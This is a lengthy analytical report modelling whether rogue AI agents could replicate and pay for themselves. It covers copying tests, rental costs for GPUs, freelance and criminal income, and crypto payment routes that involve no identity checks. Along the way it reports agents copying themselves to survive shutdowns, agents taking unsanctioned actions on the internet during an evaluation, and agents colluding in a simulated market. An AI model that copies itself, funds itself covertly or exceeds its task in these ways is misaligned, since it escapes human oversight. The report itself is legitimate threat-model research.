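In their main tests, both Palisade and Pan's team told agents to copy themselves. By December 2025, AISI had seen no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. A February 2026 test by the Shanghai AI Laboratory, described in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, complicates this somewhat. The laboratory told agents to keep a service available on a cluster of computers while an automated process kept shutting instances down. The instructions did not mention copying. Claude Sonnet 4 started new instances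 in every trial, and in 40% of trials it moved the service to a separate deployment that the shutdowns could not reach. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, moved it in 70% of trials.

This is weak evidence that agents tend to spread. A human administrator would also start more instances if a service kept losing them, and the agents worked within a cluster they had access to. But it does show that an ordinary instruction to keep something running can lead to copying.

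On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers during one of AISI's cyber evaluations. The *Incident Report* (AISI, 2026) describes how agents in 10 of 122 runs had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. The evaluation did not test replication, but the incident makes the absence of spontaneous copying up to 2025 less reassuring, because it shows that agents sometimes go well beyond their task.

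### Where the time goes

Palisade gives only a total time per copy, so any breakdown has to be calculated. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B take up about 119 GB, and those of a model with 27 billion parameters take up 54 GB at two bytes per parameter. Transfer times depend on the connection, which the table assumes runs at full speed throughout.

| Connection speed | 119 GB | 54 GB |
|---|---|---|
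| 100 megabits per second | 2 hours 39 minutes | 72 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 16 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 10 gigabits per second | 1.6 minutes | 43 seconds |

Transferring the weights takes only a few minutes on a fast connection, but on a slow one it would take up most of the setup time, and the larger model could not arrive within an hour. Most of Palisade's runs copied files between two containers on the same server, so the weights usually did not have to cross the internet.

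To start the model, the agent loads the weights from disk into the GPU's memory. Loading 119 GB takes about a minute at 2 GB per second, and might take four or five minutes from a slower disk. One short request is enough to check that the model answers.

Installation and the time the agent spends working out what to do probably account for much of the rest. Pan and colleagues describe one successful attempt by Qwen2.5-72B that took 32 steps, each with a new query to the model. At an assumed 30 seconds per step, the attempt would take 16 minutes.

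This part could shrink the most. Palisade's agents worked out the setup from scratch in each run and ended up with different scripts, folders and transfer methods. An agent that reused a setup that had already worked could skip most of these steps. But its copies would be more alike and so easier to recognise. Palisade lists varied configurations among the things that complicate detection.

Better connections or smaller models could also make transfers faster. *Evolutionary AI Control* (2026) reports that Anthropic has run contained tests of steps towards spreading across computers without access to a data centre. An agent that could spread this way would presumably need a much smaller model than the 119 GB one. For a model of a given size, the time needed to load the weights has less room to improve, because it depends on the new machine's hardware.

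API-dependent agents copy only text files, so they avoid nearly all of this. *Personality Self-Replicators* calls the technical side of copying them "pretty trivial". A few minutes per copy seems plausible for an agent that already has a server and a working API key, though none of these experiments measured the time.

A higher success rate would speed up replication by the best models only a little. If Opus 4.6 succeeded every time, the doubling time in the simulation would fall from 53 to 45 minutes. Making several copies at once would have a larger effect. If every agent attempted two copies at once, each with an 81% chance of success, the population would double in about 32 minutes, provided that sharing the connection did not slow the transfers.

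These time savings would make little difference to agents that rent their machines. The population in the earlier example that earns $60 a day per instance takes 39 days to double, and 45 minutes is less than a thousandth of that. Even for the population that earns $144 and doubles in 4.9 days, instant copying would shorten the doubling time by less than 1%. Both populations spend nearly all of their doubling time earning the money for the next machine.

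## What does it cost to run an agent on rented hardware?

In the growth examples so far, each instance rents one GPU for $2 an hour. In late 2026 that is roughly the price of an older chip, and less than half of what an established cloud company charges for a newer one. One chip per instance is also inaccurate, because the strongest open-weight models need several chips and one chip can serve several agents.

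### Rental prices in late 2026

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, lets customers reserve AI chips for a fixed period. In August 2026, *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* listed an Nvidia H100 at $4.72 to $5.19 an hour, depending on the region. In October AWS raised these prices by about 15%, according to the German market report *Amazon-Aktie* (2026).

Specialist GPU clouds tend to be cheaper. Nebius' *AI Cloud pricing* lists an H100 at $4.50 an hour on demand, so customers can start and stop when they like. Nebius also rents out idle chips at a discount, but can take them back when it needs them. Their prices start at $0.79 an hour and can change every 15 minutes.

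| Chip | Memory | AWS reservation, after the October rise | Nebius on demand | Nebius interruptible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 40 or 80 GB | $1.70–2.55 | not listed | not listed |
| H100 | 80 GB | $5.40–6.00 | $4.50 | from $0.79 |
| H200 | 141 GB | $6.90–7.90 | $5.40 | from $0.79 |
| B200 | 180 GB | about $14.20 | $8.50 | from $0.99 |
| B300 | about 270 GB | about $16.10 | $9.50 | from $0.99 |

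The AWS column adds 15% to the August prices, so it is approximate.

Marketplaces, where large and small owners rent out their machines, can be even cheaper. Spheron (2026), a competing marketplace, found H100s on Runpod for $1.99 to $2.69 an hour in the community section and $2.89 to $3.99 in the more secure section. These prices are volatile. According to overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices*, the cheapest A100 on the marketplace Vast.ai cost $0.53 an hour in mid-November, twice as much as a week earlier.

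Advertised prices also differ from what customers pay. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that an index of completed H100 rentals at specialist clouds stood at $2.74 an hour in mid-October, while the median of 36 advertised prices was $3.53. The index gives more weight to large rentals, so a small customer would probably pay closer to the advertised price.

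In May 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* put the rent at $1 to $2 an hour for one A100 and $5 to $8 for two H100s. At the median advertised price, two H100s cost $7.06 an hour, which is still within that range, but Nebius charges $9 and AWS about $11 to $12.

These prices follow a long decline and a more recent rise. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* shows the average H100 rent falling from $6.62 an hour in late 2023 to $2.79 in July 2025, then staying close to $2.80 until March 2026. Prices on long contracts began rising sooner, from $1.45–1.95 in October 2025 to $2.10–2.70 in April 2026. By late October, H100 rents had risen 35% since January, B200 rents 120% and H200 rents 160%, according to data from the firm Ornn cited in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Even the six-year-old A100 had become more expensive.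 AWS raised the price of its cheaper H200 machines three times during 2026, by nearly 60% in total.

For the population that earns $60 a day per instance, a 15% price rise like the one AWS made in October would lengthen the doubling time from 39 days to about 112, and a 25% rise would stop its growth.

### From model size to number of chips

A model's weights have to fit into the memory of the chips that run it. The memory they need is

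number of parameters × bytes per parameter

The 27-billion-parameter model takes up 54 GB at two bytes per parameter, so it fits on one 80 GB A100. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B uses only about one byte per parameter, but at 119 GB it requires two 80 GB H100s.

The strongest open-weight models are much larger. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has a trillion parameters, so its weights need 1,000 GB of memory at one byte per parameter. They fit on a server with eight H200s, which has 1,128 GB and costs $43.20 an hour at Nebius' prices, or on one with eight B200s, which has 1,440 GB and costs $68 an hour.

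Quantisation, which means using fewer bytes per parameter, reduces the memory a model needs but usually makes it somewhat less accurate. At half a byte per parameter, the 27-billion-parameter model takes up 13.5 GB and fits on a gaming card. In early December, *Cloud GPU Rental Live $/GB VRAM-hr & $/GPU-hr Index (Spot & On-Demand)*, a price-comparison page, listed a gaming card with 24 GB of memory for $0.17 an hour.

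The weights can't fill the whole memory, because the server must also store intermediate results for the text each agent is working with. These results, called the KV cache, save the model from reprocessing the whole text for every new token (a word or part of a word). The cache's size depends on the model's design and the length of the text. If it takes 0.1 MB per token and each agent works with 50,000 tokens, each agent needs 5 GB on top of the weights, which all agents on the server share.

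### How many agents share a server

To produce one token, a chip has to read the model's weights from its memory. An A100 reads about 2,000 GB per second. With the 27-billion-parameter model and one agent, it has to read 59 GB for each token, which takes about 30 milliseconds and limits the agent to 34 tokens per second. If four agents are waiting for their next token, the chip can read the weights once and use them for all four, which is called batching. It then reads 74 GB in 37 milliseconds. Each agent gets 27 tokens per second, but together they get 108, more than three times as many for the same rent.

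Memory limits how many agents a batch can include. The table assumes 5 GB per agent and another 5 GB per chip for software. The prices are Nebius' on-demand rates, except the A100's, which is $2, the upper end of Palisade's range.

| Model | Hardware | Rent per hour | Agents at once | Cost per agent-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion parameters | one A100 | $2.00 | 4 | $0.50 |
| 27 billion parameters | one B200 | $8.50 | 24 | $0.35 |
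| 122 billion parameters | two H100s | $9.00 | 6 | $1.50 |
| 1 trillion parameters | eight H200s | $43.20 | 17 | $2.54 |
| 1 trillion parameters | eight B200s | $68.00 | 80 | $0.85 |

These numbers depend on the assumptions about memory. Agents with 100,000 tokens of text would need twice as much memory, so half as many would fit. But agents spend part of their time waiting for websites and programs to respond, and a server could use that time to run others. Quantising the small model to half a byte per parameter would also help. An A100 would then have room for 12 agents at $0.17 an hour each, the same price as a single agent on the gaming card.

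Batching could make the population grow much faster. If four agents share an A100 at $2 an hour, each pays $12 a day instead of $48, and the reserve of 14 days' rent shrinks in proportion. If each agent still earned $60 a day, the population would double in 2.4 days instead of 39. Earnings might well be lower, though, because four agents would have to find four times as much paid work.

If 80 agents share a server with eight B200s, they all stop when the host shuts it down. The average loss rate may be the same as with separate machines, but a small population on a single server could disappear in a day.

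### Buying access by the token

An API-dependent agent pays per token instead of renting a chip. Companies charge separately for input (the text the model reads) and output (the text it writes). Agents use a lot of input because each turn of the loop resends most of the earlier text.

Suppose an agent takes one step a minute, sending 50,000 tokens and getting 600 back each time. That makes 3 million input tokens and 36,000 output tokens an hour. At $0.30 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, round figures for an inexpensive model, the agent costs $0.94 an hour, nearly all of it for input. Many companies charge less for text they have processed before. If 95% of the input qualifies for a 90% discount, the cost falls to $0.17 an hour. For a leading model at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, the same hour costs about $3 with the discount and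 $16 without it.

Qu and colleagues cite a similar figure of about $1 an hour for the inexpensive model MiniMax M2.5 under certain configurations. They also warn that frameworks such as OpenClaw can use very large numbers of tokens, so the cost depends on both the model and how the agent works.

A lone agent therefore usually saves money by buying tokens from a model company instead of renting hardware. It would pay $2 an hour to rent an A100 for itself, or $68 an hour for a server that can run the trillion-parameter model, while the model company spreads such costs over thousands of customers. Renting becomes competitive when a population of agents can keep its rented servers fully used. It also means the agents don't depend on a company that can refuse their requests.

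Even a server running as many agents as it can hold costs far more per token than the lowest advertised figures. NVIDIA's *Which cloud provider has the best GPU pricing for AI workloads?* (2026) claims a cost of two cents per million tokens for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on B200s. At Nebius' price of $8.50 an hour, one B200 would have to produce about 118,000 tokens per second to match that. With 24 agents and the smaller model in the table, it would produce perhaps 1,100 tokens per second, at a cost of about $2.10 per million. NVIDIA's figure is presumably for short texts and much larger batches.

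### Shortages, quotas and prepayment

An agent with enough money may still be unable to rent a chip. SemiAnalysis lists on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April 2026. In April, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September.

The shortage continued into the autumn. In October, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said AWS had largely sold out its capacity through 2027, according to CNA's *Amazon cloud capacity sold out through 2027, CEO Jassy says* (2026). He added that AWS always keeps some capacity for on-demand customers. But InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold out through 2027, with On-Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026) reports that users have trouble getting even ordinary machines on demand, at AWS and elsewhere. Jassy doesn't expect the shortage of memory and electricity to end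 in 2027, according to The Hans India's *AWS capacity sold out for 2026, much of 2027 already booked* (2026).

Sometimes even a high offer doesn't secure servers. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 long-term contract at 87,000, 910C first quoted at 66,000* describes a customer in China who tried in September 2026 to rent H100 servers for three months. The customer offered 18% more than the top of the usual price range and still found none. A rogue population that wanted servers for a few weeks would be in a similar position, because owners can rent the same machines out for a year.

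Sellers can also insist on long commitments. Tunguz (2026), a venture capitalist's analysis, reports that CoreWeave, a large specialist cloud, raised its prices by 20% and extended its minimum contracts from one year to three. According to SemiAnalysis, customers typically have to pay 25% in advance on contracts of three months or more. At April 2026 prices, the advance payment on a one-year contract is about $5,300 per H100. Renting one on demand from Nebius for two weeks costs about $1,500. The contract is much cheaper per hour, but an agent needs about three and a half times as much cash to start, and would probably lose the advance payment if the host closed its account in the second month.

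AWS charges the whole price of a reservation at booking. Renting one H100 in the United States for two weeks costs about $2,000, three times the $672 reserve in the growth example. AWS lists single H100s, but it lists A100s, H200s and B200s only in machines with eight or more chips.

Cloud companies also limit how much each account can rent. According to AI Radar, AWS lets each account reserve up to 256 machines, or 2,048 chips if each machine has eight. Large clouds commonly let new accounts rent few GPU machines or none, and decide case by case whether to raise the quota, sometimes after checking the customer's identity. If each account could rent eight chips, a population of agents running on 1,000 chips would need 125 accounts.

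Not every provider has such barriers. In July 2026, the cloud company Verda offered up to 144 GPUs through self-service, by the hour and with no minimum term. It charged $6.44 an hour for an H200, more than Nebius charges now. Interruptible machines also have no minimum term, but the provider takes them back when paying customers need them. Agents on such machines would therefore face a higher loss rate just when replacements are hardest to find.

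### When the agents' own demand raises the price

Marketplaces would run out of cards first. In mid-November, overfeed.news counted 36 offers for the four types of card at the top of its list with at least 80 GB of memory. If each offer is for one card and each card serves four to seven agents, about 150 to 250 agents would use them all. Some offers include several cards and owners list more every day, so the true figure may be several times higher.

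Specialist clouds have more, but they do not publish how many chips are free. As a very rough estimate, if each of the 34 providers in EconoTimes' sample could supply 144 chips, the number that Verda offers through self-service, they would have about 4,900 between them. At four agents per chip, those could run about 20,000 agents on the 27-billion-parameter model. If the chips were all H200s, they could run about 10,000 agents on the trillion-parameter model. In months when most providers are sold out, a tenth of these numbers may be more realistic.

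The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026) puts Nebius' cloud revenue at $575 million for the second quarter of 2026. At an average of $3 per chip-hour, that corresponds to about 88,000 chips. If 5% of them were free, Nebius alone would have 4,400, almost as many as the estimate for all 34 providers. The large clouds also hold back an unknown number of chips. The world has millions of AI chips, but most are already committed to large customers.

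Prices would rise before the chips ran out. Suppose that 4,900 chips are available for short rentals and other customers are using them. The agents would have to outbid these customers. If a 1% price rise makes the other customers give up 1% of their chips, the price will be 25% higher by the time the agents have a fifth of the chips. If they give up only 0.5%, the price will be 25% higher when the agents have about a tenth. A population earning 25% more than its initial rent would stop growing at that point, with 500 to 1,000 chips, or about 2,000 to 4,000 agents. A population earning three times its initial rent could keep bidding, and would be limited by the number of chips instead.

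Rents can more than double in under two months. According to Tunguz (2026), Ornn's index for the B200 rose from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 in late April. Demand from ordinary customers caused that rise, and another like it could price out a population of agents that had done nothing to attract attention. A fall in demand would make it easier for agents to afford hardware.

### Small models or capable ones

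A small model supports more agents on the same hardware. One B200 chip can serve 24 agents on the 27-billion-parameter model, while a server with eight B200s can handle 80 agents on the trillion-parameter model, or ten per chip. An agent costs $0.85 an hour on the larger model and $0.35 on the smaller one, so agents on the larger model have to earn about 2.4 times as much for their population to grow at the same rate. That seems a modest requirement if the larger model can finish jobs that the smaller one can't.

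The larger obstacle is the cost of starting. A server with eight B200s costs $1,632 a day whether it runs one agent or 80. If each agent earns $60 a day, it takes 28 of them to cover the rent. Keeping two weeks' rent in reserve takes nearly $23,000, compared with $672 for an A100 at $2 an hour. Small models therefore suit a small population with little money, while a large population might do better with more capable models if it can find the servers. The model that runs on the B200s costs three times as much per agent on H200s, because its weights leave so little memory free there.

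The choice becomes less stark as small models improve. Palisade tested two generations of a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, both on one A100. The older generation produced no working copies in 25 attempts, excluding refusals, and the newer one produced four in 31. The samples are small, but Qwen3.6-27B also succeeded more often than the older model with 122 billion parameters, on hardware that cost about a quarter as much to rent.

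If a new model needs a quarter of the hardware for the same work while rents rise by 35%, the cost of that work still falls by about two thirds. Better models can therefore more than offset even the price rises of 2026. They also let each chip serve more agents, so more agents can run despite the chip shortage.

How much this speeds up growth is less clear, because growth depends on the ratio of earnings to costs. Anyone can use the same small models, and a customer who can run one for $0.35 an hour ($8.40 a day) has little reason to pay an anonymous agent $60 a day for the same work. The price of that work is therefore likely to fall along with the cost of doing it. Cheaper models help a population most if its agents can do work that customers can't easily do with the same model.

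## Could agents earn enough to pay for more copies?

An agent that shares a rented A100 with three others costs about $12 a day to run, and one that buys tokens for a leading model costs about $72. Many human freelancers earn more than that in a day. Agents would therefore not need high earnings to pay for copies, but it is much less clear that they can earn any steady income without a person's help.

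### Freelance work

Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests whether AI agents can do real freelance jobs. It uses 240 projects collected from 358 freelancers on Upwork, an online freelance marketplace, in fields including animation, architecture, product design, audio and data analysis. The median project was worth $200 and took a person 11.5 hours, but some large ones raised the average value to $632.60.

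*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of AI agents on freelance projects. Each agent gets the client's brief and files. Three evaluators compare its work with what the freelancer delivered and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent in the 2025 paper met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Less than a year later, Claude Fable 5 met it on 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The ranking does not yet include newer models such as Claude Opus 5, so the best current agents may do better.

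An agent has to pay for every attempt, including those the client rejects. The table multiplies each success rate by the average project value and compares the result with the most the testers let the agent spend on a project.

| Agent | Acceptable projects | Average income per attempt | Spending limit per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best agent of October 2025 | 2.5% | $16 | $30 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $40 | $50 |
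| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $53 | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $100 | $150 |

The Center for AI Safety set the newer limits high enough that few projects would reach them, so average spending was below the limits. Fable 5 would break even if it spent $100 per attempt on average, and Opus 4.8 would make a small profit even if it always spent the full $50. These estimates assume that the projects the agents complete are worth as much as the ones they fail. That may be roughly right, because the agents did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. But if Fable 5 succeeded mostly on $200 projects, it would earn only $32 per attempt.

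On paper, some agents are already close to break-even or past it. An agent built on Opus 4.8 that makes one attempt a day and spends $30 on it would have about $23 a day left over on average. If each new agent needs two weeks' spending in reserve, the population would double in 13 days if no agents were lost. However, 1,000 such agents would have to find 1,000 clients every day, and would disappoint more than 900 of them. Clients who reject work usually don't pay for it, and on a marketplace they can also leave a bad rating.

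Agents could avoid some of this by delivering only their good work, but they are poor at recognising it. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge from a leading AI agent. The judge approved 18.8% of Opus 4.8's projects, while human evaluators approved 8.3%. An agent that delivered only what this judge approved would still have more than half of its work rejected. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. An automated judge can easily miss this unless it opens and inspects the 3D file.

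The test also leaves out much of a freelancer's job. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that its tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. The designers excluded projects that required direct contact with clients, but an agent that supports itself has to find clients, work out what they want and deal with complaints.

However, an agent can choose which kinds of job to accept. Scale AI reports that early successes were concentrated in audio, image generation, report writing and data retrieval. An agent that specialised in one of these might therefore do far better than the average suggests. It could also pay people to do the parts of a job it can't. Edgecliffe-Johnson (2026), in *Upwork’s CEO on the AI agents that try to hire human workers*, reports that clients' agents have been posting job advertisements on Upwork for this purpose,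 so far without much success.

### Running a shop

An agent that runs a business has to keep earning for months. *Vending-Bench 2*, a test from the AI safety company Andon Labs, has agents run a vending machine business for one simulated year. They set prices, order stock and negotiate with suppliers, some of whom are hostile, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The score is the money they have at the end of the year, averaged over five runs.

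In the summer of 2026, Andon Labs had three agents run competing vending machines on one simulated street. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). That is at most $31 a day, which would pay for a quarter of an A100 but not for a day of tokens from a leading model. A vending machine probably needs only a few decisions a day, though, so one agent could run several and spread the cost across them, but it would need people to fill the machines.

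Agents have struggled more with real customers than with simulated ones. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs let agents run small shops in offices. Futurism describes a version at a newspaper, where one agent ran a large vending kiosk and another acted as chief executive. The agents started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live betta fish, and ended in what Futurism calls financial ruin. Office customers can argue with an agent or trick it in ways that simulations only partly reproduce. But the agents used older models than Opus 5, so their failure is weak evidence about what current agents could do.

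Agents have also reportedly made money online. Qu and colleagues cite a report by Benavides, whose agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week from a platform that pays for content. That is about $29 a day, but the figure is self-reported, and Qu and colleagues give no costs to compare it with. It also covers only one week, and the income could fall if the platform changed its rules or other people copied the idea.

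### Money from crime

Criminal income could be much larger. The FBI received reports of $16.6 billion in losses to internet crime in 2024, or about $45 million a day. That would be enough to rent more than 900,000 instances at $48 a day each. But human criminals already compete for this money, and they have their own costs.

The profit can also be small. In December 2025, Anthropic published a study of how much agents could take, in simulation, from smart contracts (programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency). GPT-5 examined 2,849 recent contracts at a token cost of $3,476 and found flaws worth $3,694, for a profit of $218, or about 6% of the cost.

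Cheaper models would increase this margin, but more copies would add little income. The money in a contract can usually be taken only once, so a hundred agents would get through the same 2,849 contracts faster but take no more in total. The contracts' owners can also use the same models to find and fix the flaws first.

### A fleet that rents its own servers

EternalSeedBox, a program that pays for its own copies, shows how income turns into growth. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (Dogariu and Pouwelse, 2026) describes the program, which is designed to share freely licensed videos from servers it rents with Bitcoin. Each server, or node, has its own wallet and costs €98 for 30 days, or €3.27 a day.

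Every twelve hours, a node checks how many days of rent it can afford. It normally creates a new node only if it can keep 90 days' rent for itself. To create one, it rents a server, pays for the first 30 days and sends the new node 40% of its remaining Bitcoin. A node whose lease is about to end sends its Bitcoin to the richest node it can find.

Dogariu and Pouwelse ran the program on a single workstation, with imitations of the Bitcoin network and of the marketplace that rents out the servers. A simulated day took about 22 seconds.

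In one run, the first node started with €10,000 and the fleet had no other income. The fleet grew to 33 nodes within 25 days, doubling about every five days, and then stopped growing. The first node expired on day 49 and the last on day 153. Copying had only divided a fixed sum among more servers. At €3.27 a day, €10,000 pays for about 3,060 days of server time, which is 93 days for each of 33 nodes or more than eight years for a single node that never copies itself.

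In the other run, Dogariu and Pouwelse gave the nodes an invented income of about ten times the rent. They set it that high because the simulated Bitcoin network lost roughly half of the payments. The fleet reached about 70 nodes in 60 days, a doubling time of just under 10 days.

Part of this growth came from savings too. The first node started with about €1,000 in its wallet, enough to set up several others almost immediately. If the savings paid for the first four nodes, the later doublings took about 15 days each. After day 200, nodes added about 2% to 3% to their number each day while they were receiving income. Without losses, that rate would double the number of nodes every 24 to 35 days. The simulated network lost more payments as the run went on, which may explain the slower growth.

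Under the rules, a typical node can copy itself once it has 160 days' rent. It keeps 90 days' worth and gives the new node 70. Before they can copy themselves again, the old node has to save another 70 days' rent and the new one 90, an average of 80. At a more realistic income of 25% more than rent, each node would save a quarter of a day's rent per day, so the fleet would double in about 320 days. The population that earns $60 a day on a GPU that rents for $48 has the same margin but doubles in 39 days, because its instances hold only 14 days' rent.

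In the simulation, each new node inherited its parent's level of caution with a small random change, and more cautious nodes kept more money in reserve before copying themselves. The less cautious half of the nodes reproduced about 50% faster while income was flowing and died slightly less often when it stopped. A population that copied itself in this way might therefore evolve towards smaller reserves and faster growth. Dogariu and Pouwelse think caution showed no benefit because the pauses in income were short, so a long period without income might reverse the result.

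Dogariu and Pouwelse imposed the pauses because the workstation could run only about 60 to 80 nodes. They stopped the income when the fleet reached 60 nodes and restarted it when the number fell to 40, so the run can't show where growth would have levelled off. No hosting company shut down any nodes, so nodes disappeared only when they ran out of money for rent.

The nodes also did not run an AI model. They followed fixed rules on cheap servers without GPUs. At $2 an hour, €10,000 would rent one A100 for roughly 200 to 250 days, enough for two instances under the same rules instead of 33 nodes.

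Dogariu and Pouwelse leave open who would pay for the service. To cover its rent, the fleet would have to charge about €241 a month per terabyte, roughly ten times what large cloud companies charge for storage. Dogariu and Pouwelse expect customers to pay that much only for material that other services might remove.

### When copies compete with each other

An agent may earn enough to pay for one copy but not for a thousand, because the copies would compete for the same work. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2025) studies this kind of competition in a simulated job market. In each round, an agent either bids for jobs or trains to improve its skills. The platform chooses among bids based on price and the agents' ratings.

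In one experiment, eight language models and two simple fixed strategies competed for 16 jobs in each of 100 rounds. The open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B won the most work, about 15% of the total, largely by bidding low. Its winning bids averaged 55% of the client's budget, compared with 74% for GPT-5. An agent that could earn $60 a day by charging clients their full budget would earn $33 at GPT-OSS-120B's prices, less than a day's rent for an A100 GPU. When the platform revealed the previous round's winning prices, agents undercut each other and prices kept falling.

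Agents could try to agree on prices, but such agreements break easily. In the Vending-Bench competition, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it. Copies that share a wallet would have less reason to undercut each other, since one copy's gain would be offset by another's loss.

New copies also start without a rating. Chiu and colleagues found that when agents can do several jobs at once, those with the best ratings take a disproportionate share of the work. In their simulation, work was most concentrated when all jobs were of one type. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all agents get the same amount of work and approaches 1 if one agent gets nearly all of it, was 0.70 with one type of job and 0.24 with 64. A rogue population would therefore gain from spreading its copies over different kinds of work. If they all did the same work, the established copies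 would take most of the jobs, while the new ones would still have to pay rent from the first day.

Prices on a real marketplace have fallen where AI does much of the work. Upwork (2026) reports that contracts for generative AI and creative production grew by 90% in a year, while earnings per contract fell by 13%. A 13% fall in income would lengthen the doubling time from 39 to 111 days for the population that earns $60 a day, and from 4.9 to 6 days for the one that earns $144.

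But Upwork's figures also imply that total spending on this work rose by about 65%. An agent could make up for lower prices by doing more jobs, if it had the capacity and could find clients.

SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA that followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from 2021 to early 2026. It reports that demand fell by about 7% in the categories most exposed to language models. The hourly rate became a better predictor of who was hired, while profiles, education, job history and ratings together became about 8% less useful. This makes it a little easier for an unknown agent to win work, but mainly by charging less.

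### How large are the markets?

The usual reply to the argument about competition is that a small population hardly affects a large market. A thousand instances each earning $60 a day take in about $22 million a year, a tiny fraction of what the world spends on digital work.

The agents would be more noticeable on a single marketplace. The freelancers in the UCLA study completed about 2.26 million contracts in just over five years, or roughly 1,200 a day. At $200 per job, a thousand instances would need 300 jobs a day to earn $60 each. That is a quarter of the study's daily total, though a smaller share of all Upwork jobs, since the site has other freelancers too. If the agents spread over many marketplaces and kinds of work, competition among copies would probably matter little until there were tens of thousands of them.

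So the reply seems right about competition between copies, at least in the early stages. It is weaker against competition from authorised agents, which does not depend on the number of rogue agents. Companies that sell the same work can push the price down towards their own costs even if there are only ten rogue agents.

To grow, a rogue agent would then need to charge more than these companies, because it also has to pay to replace the instances it loses. If it keeps two weeks' costs in reserve and loses 2% of its instances a day, replacements add 28% to its running costs. Authorised companies have overheads such as staff and taxes, which might cancel out the agent's disadvantage. But they can also sign contracts and offer refunds, so customers have good reasons to prefer them at the same price.

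Prices take time to fall to that level, and a rogue population could grow in the meantime. When a new model can do work that used to require a person, the first agents to offer it can charge close to a person's price. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose sixfold within a year, which suggests that such opportunities appear often. Growth depends heavily on how long each one lasts. If prices held for a month, a population that earns $144 a day could double six times, while one that earns $60 a day would not double even once.

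Complex work may also stay profitable for longer. Upwork reports that earnings rose by 45% in a year for freelancers doing more complex work with AI. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. Upwork attributes the higher value of such work to human expertise and judgement, though this claim may be self-serving because the company sells access to freelancers. But clients with large budgets probably want someone they can hold responsible, and they can't hold an anonymous agent responsible.

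Authorised companies refuse some work, such as fraud or hosting material that others have taken down, so prices for it can stay well above the cost of computing. This work is also more likely to bring complaints from victims and copyright owners, so a population that depends on it would probably lose instances faster.

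## How do payment systems limit an agent that has money?

To pay for another GPU, an agent must get its earnings to a hosting company. On the way, the money may pass through a bank, a freelance platform, a crypto exchange and the issuer of a digital currency, and each of them can delay, refuse or freeze it.

Suppose an agent sells a piece of work for $200 on a freelance marketplace, converts the money to cryptocurrency and uses it to rent a server. The table traces the payment through these steps.

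| Where the money is | What can stop it | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's bank or card network | The bank declines the payment, or the customer disputes it afterwards | Seconds to approve, but customers can often dispute a card payment for about 120 days |
| Freelance platform | The platform holds the earnings or suspends the account | On Upwork, up to 14 days for the client to review fixed-price work, then a five-day hold |
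| Bank account | The bank refuses to open the account, or freezes it | One to three business days for an ordinary US transfer |
| Crypto exchange | The exchange asks for identification or blocks a withdrawal | Minutes, or much longer if something looks suspicious |
| Stablecoin issuer | The issuer freezes the tokens | Seconds |
| Hosting provider | The provider doesn't take this form of payment, or doesn't want this customer | None |

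The bank account and the exchange are the hardest points for an agent, because banks and exchanges normally have to establish who their customers are. If the agent's customer pays in cryptocurrency, the money goes straight to the agent's wallet and only the last two rows apply.

### Why a wallet needs no name

Any program can generate a crypto wallet, which consists of a secret key and an address derived from it. The owner signs each payment with the key, and the computers that maintain the blockchain (a shared public ledger) check that the signature matches the address. They don't check who signed, and no company has to open an account. Qu and colleagues add that nobody can disable such a wallet at the protocol level.

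An agent that holds the key to its own crypto wallet can still lose the use of some of the money in it. Most payments by software use stablecoins, tokens that an issuer promises to redeem for a dollar each. A stablecoin is a program on a blockchain, and issuers such as Circle, the American company behind USDC, can use that program to block an address. The owner can then no longer move that issuer's stablecoins from the address, though the key still works for Bitcoin, which has no issuer.

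Converting cryptocurrency to ordinary money usually requires going through a licensed company that has its own bank account. Allen and colleagues trace the American approach back to 2013 guidance from FinCEN, the US Treasury's office for financial crime. The guidance classified companies that exchange or administer virtual currency as money transmitters, but not people who only use it.

### What the rules require

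Later rules mostly follow the same division. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, extended its standards to crypto businesses in October 2018 and added the details in June 2019. Exchanges and companies that keep crypto for customers must be licensed or registered, identify their customers, and pass on the names of sender and recipient with transfers (the "travel rule"). The standards bind companies only once a country has put them into law, and countries have done so unevenly. A transfer between two private wallets involves no such company, so these duties don't apply to it.

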